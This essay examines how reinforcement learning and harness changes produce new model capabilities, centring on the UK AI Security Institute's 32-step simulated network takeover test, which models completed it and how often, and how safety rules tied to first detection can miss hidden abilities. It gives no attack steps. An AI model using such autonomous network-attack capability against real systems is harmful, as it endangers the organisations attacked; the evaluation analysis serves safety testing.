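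Training on short combinations of problems can help models solve longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second required the answer to the first. After this training, a model with 4 billion weights solved 69% of three-problem chains, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Since the model trained without such combinations already solved 40% of the chains, the result shows better generalisation, not the first instance of a new capability.

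### Multiplying the chances of each step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, offer an explanation of how sharpening old skills can produce a new one. If a task needs *M* steps, and the model gets each right with probability *q*, it solves the whole task with probability *q*ᴹ, as with answers of several digits. Here, though, the formula also determines whether training can start at all. With ten steps and groups of 16 rollouts:

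| Each step right | All ten steps right | Groups that contain a success |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in 9,537 | 0.17% |
| 60% | 1 in 165 | 9% |
| 80% | 1 in 9 | 84% |

If a model gets each step right 40% of the time, GRPO will hardly ever receive a gradient from the full ten-step task, but it can easily train the model on single steps. Once the model gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves the whole task about once in nine attempts, and training on that task can begin.

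Wang and colleagues tested this on four invented symbol systems with unfamiliar rules. One describes movements forwards and backwards in a code based on the number seven. They trained and rewarded models only on expressions with a single operation, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations. Of the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% afterwards. The average success rate on these newly solved problems was about 60%.

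Success on whole expressions also closely followed the product of the success rates on their steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. These correlations don't rule out other influences, and the formula assumes that the steps are independent, which is only approximately true. Training also did some harm, particularly to Llama and Gemma models, which got worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

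Wang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new capabilities. They are right if a capability is a kind of task that a system solves well above chance, because the models could do the longer tasks only after training. Someone who counts only the individual operations as skills could describe the same experiment as sharpening. Under both descriptions, the training signal acted on single steps, and success on longer tasks followed from that.

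### What pass@k can prove about absence

A score of zero only sets an upper limit on a model's success rate. If *n* attempts all fail, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, or 2.3% for 128 attempts. Wang and colleagues use this limit, but they go too far when they treat success at rates below it as practically impossible. In their example, a model that has a 30% chance of getting each of five steps right solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. That model would solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts in about 27% of tests.

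Failures across a family of problems provide stronger evidence. Sun and colleagues' HAS family has 100 test problems, so 128 failed attempts at each make 12,800 failures. That puts the average success rate below about 1 in 4,300, but does not rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

Success over many attempts can also come from lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 256 times would get a given problem right about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read through the reasoning on difficult problems. For five of six AIME problems that the original model rarely solved, they found at least one valid line of reasoning. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in programming problems, because they almost never pass a full set of tests.

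No number of failed attempts can prove that a behaviour is completely absent from a language model, because the model gives every sequence some probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. Whether reinforcement learning can start from chance successes depends on both the model and the number of rollouts in the training run. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million attempts would probably not appear in a run that samples a million, but it would appear about a hundred times in a run that samples a billion.

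### Results from 2026

Later work mostly supports Yue and colleagues about ordinary training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models of 7 to 8 billion weights before and after standard reinforcement learning on mathematics. The share of problems they solved within 256 attempts fell by half a percentage point on average. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors, takes the same view in a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand".

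Cai and colleagues then added a small amount of supervised training. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the current model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher model's solutions, and then returned to GRPO. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the original models. This suggests that a few examples can bring many other problems within reach of reinforcement learning. Because the gain came from both kinds of training together, it is not evidence that reinforcement learning can find the missing solutions unaided.

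*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) supplies the beginning of a correct solution and lets the model complete it. The method adjusts the length of this beginning so that the model succeeds some of the time, and it trains the model only on the part the model writes. In the ten-step example, where each step has a 40% chance of success, supplying the first seven steps would raise the chance of a correct solution from 1 in 9,537 to 6.4%, and about 65% of groups of 16 would then contain at least one success. The method made many previously unsolved problems learnable, and the model was given no such help in the final tests.

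Both methods start from a correct solution, so neither can be used on a problem that nobody has solved. Easier versions of the task and tests that reward partial success do not need a known solution. But someone has to find versions or tests that move the model towards solving the full task, and the failures on two-branch graphs and PREPEND show that this can be difficult.

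## The first completion of a 32-step network attack test

When a small research model learned to program toy factories, the researchers could test it before training, count its successes at every step and repeat the run. Outsiders can't do any of this with the strongest commercial models, because they get only a finished model or at most a few versions of it. They have to infer from test results when a capability might have arisen. A hacking test from April 2026, in which a language model took over an entire simulated company network for the first time, shows how hard that inference is.

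### The simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often gets access to new models before their release, built the simulation and called it "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 computers in four sections. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, from exploring its surroundings to taking full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt has a limit of 100 million tokens, which cost roughly $85 with two of the models tested, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

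The simulation is an easier target than many real networks. It has no defenders, models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route through it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, from the AI company Anthropic, completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished in 3 of 10. The Chinese model Kimi K3 finished in 1 of 10 attempts in July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by AISI and its American counterpart.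 By then, four other models had finished.

### From 32 steps to one

If every step has the same independent chance of success and one failure ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is the success rate per step raised to the 32nd power, as in the formula for answers of several digits. Finishing 3 of 10 attempts would then take a success rate of 96.3% per step, since 0.963³² is about 0.30, and finishing 6 of 10 would take 98.4%. Reducing the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would be enough to double the number of completions.

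The average number of steps provides a check on these assumptions. If each step succeeds with probability *q*, the average attempt completes *q* + *q*² + … + *q*³² steps. At 96.3% that comes to 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. We can also start from the averages and calculate how often each model should have finished:

| Model | Average steps | Success rate per step that gives this average | Predicted completions | Actual completions |
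|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 2.2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 95.8% | 2.5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 97.6% | 4.6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 99.3% | 8 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

In every row, the models finished less often than predicted. Chance could explain any one of these differences, but all go in the same direction, which suggests that the later steps are harder or that models run out of tokens before reaching them.

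The way an attempt works also makes it implausible that the steps are independent. A model that fails at a step can try again until it has used up its tokens, so an early delay leaves fewer tokens for later steps. What it learns about the network at one step may help with several others, and a missing skill may hold it back at more than one step. Some steps are also harder than others. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that such curves don't show whether a model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

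The 96.3% figure is therefore only an illustration. A model that always passed 31 steps and passed the remaining one 30% of the time would also finish in 3 of 10 attempts, and raising its pass rate on that one step to 60% would let it finish in 6 of 10. If Mythos Preview was slightly better than its predecessors at everything, its first completion required no new skill. But the completion may have depended on the first instance of a particular skill if one step had stopped every earlier model. The published averages are not enough to tell which of these happened, but records of where each attempt stopped might be.

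### What ten attempts can miss

Ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 may therefore have been able to complete the attack occasionally. Its average was only one step below that of Kimi K3, which finished once. If both models succeeded in 10% of attempts and each made ten attempts, there would be about a 45% chance that only one of them would ever complete the attack.

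AISI tested older models less thoroughly. Four of them, including Claude Opus 4.5, had only five attempts with the full 100 million tokens, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never had more than 10 million. But AISI is less likely to have missed a completion by these models. Opus 4.5, for example, got about as far as GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps.

The improvement from 3 completions to 6 could also be luck. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good, nine completions in 20 attempts would split 6 to 3 or more unevenly about 37% of the time. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", gives better evidence of a real improvement, because the first checkpoint could not complete it and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower tests attacks on industrial equipment, but the first checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came before the equipment,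 so its failure revealed little about whether it could attack the equipment.

### Two scores for one model

A test result also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and determines what the model can carry over from one request to the next. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports two scores for Astra from the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The second run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the first.

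No training took place between the two tests, so training cannot explain the difference of 37 percentage points. Astra still scored 96.7% with the second harness when its reasoning effort was set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That was 34 points more than it scored with the standard harness at maximum effort.

Astra did well with both harnesses, so neither would have hidden its ability completely. An example from July comes closer to that. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game with a harness that retained its reasoning. No leading model on the benchmark's public leaderboard had solved any level of that game beyond the first, so anyone who relied on the leaderboard would have concluded that no model could. This is only one game,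 and OpenAI has an interest in showing its model at its best.

Whether the standard harness hid an ability or the other harness supplied part of it depends partly on how capability is defined. If a capability is a property of the weights, the other harness revealed it, but if it is a property of the whole system, changing the harness can produce a first instance without any training. The distinction matters for explaining what training did, but much less for judging danger, because people who use a model can often choose the harness.

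### Abilities that plain prompts did not reveal

No one can check how long a commercial model had an ability before a test revealed it. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) could check this for the small image generators in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They trained the generators on 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested whether the generators could draw a small blue circle, which was not in the training data. Each prompt was a set of numbers specifying colour and size.

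The researchers tried to get small blue circles from successive checkpoints in three ways: with a plain prompt, with a prompt that exaggerated the blue value, and with a plain prompt while directly strengthening the network's internal signal for blue. With plain prompts, some of the five runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, while others failed. With either of the other methods, all five runs succeeded from about step 6,000. A tester using only plain prompts would have dated the ability about 2,000 steps too late in some runs and missed it in others.

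Strengthening the signal for blue did not work before about step 6,000, so the network must have learned something essential by then. The stronger signal may still give the network part of the answer, just as inserting later attention patterns gave language models part of the solution to copying tasks. Park and colleagues also inserted the prompt-processing part of a finished network into earlier checkpoints. Plain prompts then began to work at about the same point as the other two methods, which is good evidence that the later training mainly connected the prompts to an ability that was already there.

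The networks saw no small blue circles in training. Training rewarded them for getting colour and size right in the pictures they did see, and these skills also worked in the new combination. Increasing the difference between red and blue made the networks learn to control colour sooner. The first small blue circle therefore came from skills that lowered the loss on their own.

The researchers suggest that generative models in general acquire hidden abilities suddenly and at a consistent time in training. The five runs support consistent timing for this task. The evidence for suddenness is weaker because it depends on a steep rise in accuracy, which also occurs in the two-weight network.

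The delay was even longer in a test with photographs of faces. The training pictures included no women wearing hats, and plain prompts for that combination still failed after two million steps, although changes made inside the network began to produce it at around step 500,000. The experiments tested only simple combinations of two features, mostly on artificial data, so they give no estimate of how long such delays last in large language models.

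### What training records could settle

AISI's results show when its testers first saw a model finish The Last Ones. To find out when the ability first existed, Anthropic would have to run the simulation many times on checkpoints saved throughout training, with harnesses that bring out as much of the model's ability as possible. The records needed to interpret such results are not public.

Even an exact date would not establish the cause. If the training text described similar attacks in full, the model could have learned them by predicting that text. If reinforcement learning rewarded separate hacking exercises, each step could have become more reliable until the model could complete the whole chain, as happened with the invented symbol systems. Training on longer attacks with credit for partial progress could have taught the chain more directly. Outsiders also cannot repeat the training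 with other random seeds to see whether chance played a part.

The order of AISI's results fits the precursor explanation. Before the simulations, AISI tested models on exercises that each require a specific skill. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, a year before a model first completed the full chain. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. The order alone is weak evidence, though, and the chain may also require a quite different ability, such as keeping to a plan for hours.

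### Rules that depend on first detection

Some safety rules require stronger protections once a test has detected a dangerous capability. These rules work only if the test detects the capability before it can do serious harm. A hidden ability may be harmless while nobody can draw it out, but users may find a way to do so after the model's release. A slightly exaggerated prompt was enough to reveal the hidden ability of the image generators.

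More attempts would reduce the risk of missing rare successes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds 1% of the time, testers need about 300 attempts. At $85 each, these would cost about $25,000. An attacker might accept a 1% success rate if failures had no consequences, but in a defended network each failure risks raising an alarm.

A rule can also take effect before a model completes the whole test. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, would have triggered a rule set at an average of 16 steps, about two months before AISI reported the first full completion. But such a rule also imposes precautions on some models that cannot carry out the full attack.

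One test per model is not enough, since a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did better than the earlier one under the same name. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that some people who considered Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 were relying on results from an earlier version. A new harness can also improve a model's performance without changing its weights. This matters especially for models such as Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall those copies if a better harness later reveals a dangerous ability. A rule for such models therefore needs a larger safety margin from the start.

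Testers also need new tests before models solve the old ones. AISI built a harder simulation, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no planted attack route. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the simulation took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. A rule based on completing Zero Energy would therefore have given no warning between one generation of models and the next.

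AISI calls these results a floor for what the models can do, but that applies to their performance in the simulation, which had no human defenders. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. A rule based on such a test could therefore take effect too early for attacks on well-defended networks, even if too late for attacks on weakly defended ones.
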